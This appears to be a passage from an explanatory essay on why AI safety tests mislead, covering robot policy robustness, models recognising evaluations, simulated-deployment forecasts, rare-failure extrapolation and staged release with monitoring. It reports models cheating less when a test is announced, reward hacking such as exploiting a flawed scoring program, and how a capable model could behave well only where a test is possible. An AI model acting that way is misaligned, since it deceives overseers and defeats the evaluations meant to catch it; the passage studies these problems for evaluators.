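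A single change to how the robot carries out its actions explains most of the low figures in the last column. It reduced 15 of the 17 policies to a success rate of 5% or less, while X-VLA still succeeded 71.7% of the time and LingBot-VA 86.7%. Researchers rarely test this kind of change. Wibowo and colleagues examined a selection of reinforcement-learning studies, and none changed how the system observes its surroundings or carries out the policy.

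Some failures resemble that of the CoinRun policy, which ran past the coin. When the researchers moved the target object, policies still reached for its usual place. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless text, policies made almost the same movements as before. The researchers caution that these examples don't prove memorisation, but the examples do show how a policy can score well on the original test without using the information the test appears to require.

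A test can include the right kind of change and still mislead if the change happens at a different time than it would in use. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the target location for an object was changed before the task began, but 29.2% when it was changed during the task. The pattern reversed for camera changes, with success rates of 6.3% when the change was made beforehand and 60.8% when it was made during the task. Changes made beforehand also lowered the scores of the two policies in the comparison that were designed to be robust, by 33.1 and 35.4 points, slightly more than the average drop of 32.1.

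### When a model recognises a test

The robots' developers could fix each of these gaps by testing under the missing condition. This doesn't work if the model behaves differently because it is in a test.

A test may contain cues that are absent in use, such as an oddly convenient opportunity to cheat, a fictional company name or a tool that returns implausible results. If the model's behaviour depends on such a cue as well as on the request, the test estimates the average outcome with the cue present, while users experience the average outcome without it.

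Reweighting can correct for ordinary covariate shift, but it can't here because the data contain no cases with c = 0. Two models that behave identically when c = 1 produce identical test results, even if one is harmless in use and the other fails every time. The worst-case bounds are also uninformative. The total-variation distance between test and use is 1, so the bound is just the worst possible outcome.

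Evaluators can still learn a little from a test if the model doesn't recognise every case as a test. Suppose a model recognises 960 of 1,000 test cases and behaves perfectly in them, but fails in 5% of the cases it takes for real use. The test would find about two failures, a rate of 0.2%, while the rate in use would be 5%. If evaluators knew which 40 cases the model had taken for real use, they could estimate the failure rate from those alone, and the estimate would be right on average. But two failures in 40 cases are compatible with any rate from about 0.6% to 17%, and the sample shrinks further as the model gets better at recognising tests.

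Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but a test of whether a model would do something dangerous has to prevent the danger, while a useful deployment gives the model real power to affect things. This difference is hard to remove, and a capable model might use it to infer from the size of an opportunity whether it is being tested. The model wouldn't need to classify every case correctly, because it could behave well whenever a test was possible and misbehave only in the few situations that no tester could have staged.

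### Suspicion and changed behaviour

Models now often remark that they may be in a test. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one evaluation covered by *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

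These figures measure what models write about their situation. A model can suspect a test and still do what it would have done otherwise, so a rate of 96% does not mean that 96% of the results are wrong. If models also suspected a test in most real conversations, their suspicion would not distinguish tests from use. To show that recognition distorts a test, researchers have to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

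In one such experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

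Peralice also ran a larger set of such temptations, in which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 exploited a flawed scoring program on an ordinary programming task, and peralice's impression was that it cheats about as much as Opus 5.5 outside obvious traps. If so, much of its apparent improvement comes from recognising the traps.

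Researchers can also change a model's belief that it is being tested by altering its internal features. In tests of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed features that respond to fake or suspicious content. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, reports that the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is evidence that the belief affects behavior, though suppressing a feature may also disturb other things it helps the model do.

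Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

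When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were in a test, the models' success rate did not change significantly. Telling them the test's true objective raised the rate substantially, and telling them a false one lowered it. A model that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might try to get around a restriction it would respect in ordinary work.

This may explain why peralice's added line worked so well on Fable 5.2. The line announced a test and also stated that the test measured behaviour. If the model's guess about the objective is what matters, then counting how often models mention tests is a poor guide to the size or direction of the error in the results.

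### Tests built from real conversations

One way to remove the cue is to test models on real requests. OpenAI argues that the results are then closer to behaviour in deployment and less affected by models recognising a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations between users and an existing OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies containing each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers check the forecast by running the same grader on its real conversations.

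They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. Across this release and two earlier ones, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The new model classified conversations as tests about as rarely in these simulations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

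The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. Williams and colleagues therefore compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first uses the previous model's rate for each kind of misbehaviour. The second, which covers only forbidden content, extrapolates from tests with prompts that had caused trouble before. The table shows how often the simulation came closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate.

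| Simulation was closer than | Rate changed by less than 1.5 times | Rate changed by at least 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model's rate | 3 of 9 kinds | 8 of 11 kinds |
| Tests with difficult prompts | 2 of 5 kinds | 4 of 4 kinds |

The simulation predicted better than assuming no change when behaviour had changed, and worse when it hadn't. Averaged over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, it was not significantly better (p = 0.66). The forecasts for asylum seekers followed the same pattern, since old data predict well when little has changed. Large changes matter more for a decision about release. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

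The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. These have the right mix of requests, so any remaining error comes from the simulation, for example because a tool does not respond as it would in real use. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If the simulation had been perfect, the change in the mix of conversations would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulated tool more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

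The method therefore provides evidence with a known track record, but it doesn't provide a bound. The record also leaves out business customers, OpenAI's programming product and conversations with attached files. Each simulation covers only one reply, so it misses how users adapt to the new model. Because the same grader produced the forecasts and the results, only an audit with trusted labels could reveal a mistake that it makes in both.

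Outside evaluators lack access to users' conversations, which companies keep private. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The forecasts were weaker but still informative, so outside evaluators can do at least a rough version of the test.

### Forecasting rare failures

A failure that occurs once in a million requests is too rare for any practical test to catch, but it will happen regularly once a model answers millions of requests a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) forecasts such failures by extrapolating from how close a model comes to failing.

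A model that refuses a request still has some probability p of complying on another try. For a specific harmful answer, researchers can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the model never produces that answer. Most requests in a test have a tiny p, but a few have a larger one. Jones and colleagues convert each p to −log(−log p) and find that, among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given value falls roughly in a straight line as that value rises. They fit the line to the highest values in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected in deployment.

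Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent of the riskiest request's p by the same factor, which is less than 1. Suppose that in a test with 1,000 requests the riskiest has p = 10⁻⁶ and the tenth riskiest has p = 10⁻⁸. About one request in 1,000 is as risky as the riskiest, and about one in 100 is as risky as the tenth riskiest, so a tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by 6/8 = 0.75.

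| Requests | Exponent | Chance of failure on the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | −4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | −2.5 | 1 in 340 |

Jones and colleagues report successfully forecasting behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. The table extrapolates by the same factor.

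The forecast is sensitive to the slope of the line. If the factor were 0.70 instead of 0.75, the chance in the last row would be about 1 in 114, three times as high. The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested range and that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. The second assumption would fail if new kinds of requests appeared, or if the model recognised the test, because its values of p would then describe only its behaviour in tests. The actual risk could therefore be higher than the forecast.

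### Staged release with monitoring

In a staged release, developers first give a model to a small group of users or staff, watch what it does, and expand access only if the results are good. This can reveal behaviour that tests miss, because the requests and their consequences are real, but it also means that failures can do real harm.

OpenAI reports that it paused an internal release of a model designed for long tasks after incidents. It then added monitoring that examines whole sequences of actions, because steps that are each acceptable can together lead to an unacceptable result. Penalties on single actions can also miss such sequences, as the glucose-control policy showed. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and found that models which improved on these tests behaved more safely in later use. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists monitoring alongside fixed tests,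 simulated deployment and deliberate attempts to provoke failures.

A staged release can put a statistical upper bound on the failure rate. If n randomly chosen conversations contain no failures, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 30,000 such conversations give a bound of about 1 in 10,000. This calculation needs no assumptions about how rare failures are distributed or whether the model recognises tests, but it does assume that any failure would have been noticed. If the monitor catches only 60% of failures, the bound rises to 3/(0.6 × 30,000), or 1 in 6,000. At 10 million conversations a month, that would allow almost 1,700 failures a month.

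Developers also need to know how many failures their monitor misses, and this is becoming harder to determine. The AI Security Institute finds that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Many monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, which can become misleading under training pressure, as it did in Google's small training run.

The bound applies only to the conditions of the stage it was measured in. Early users may be more careful than later ones, and developers often give a model more tools and authority as their confidence grows. If the invented company let its assistant issue refunds only after 30,000 clean conversations, none of those conversations could show how the assistant would handle refunds.
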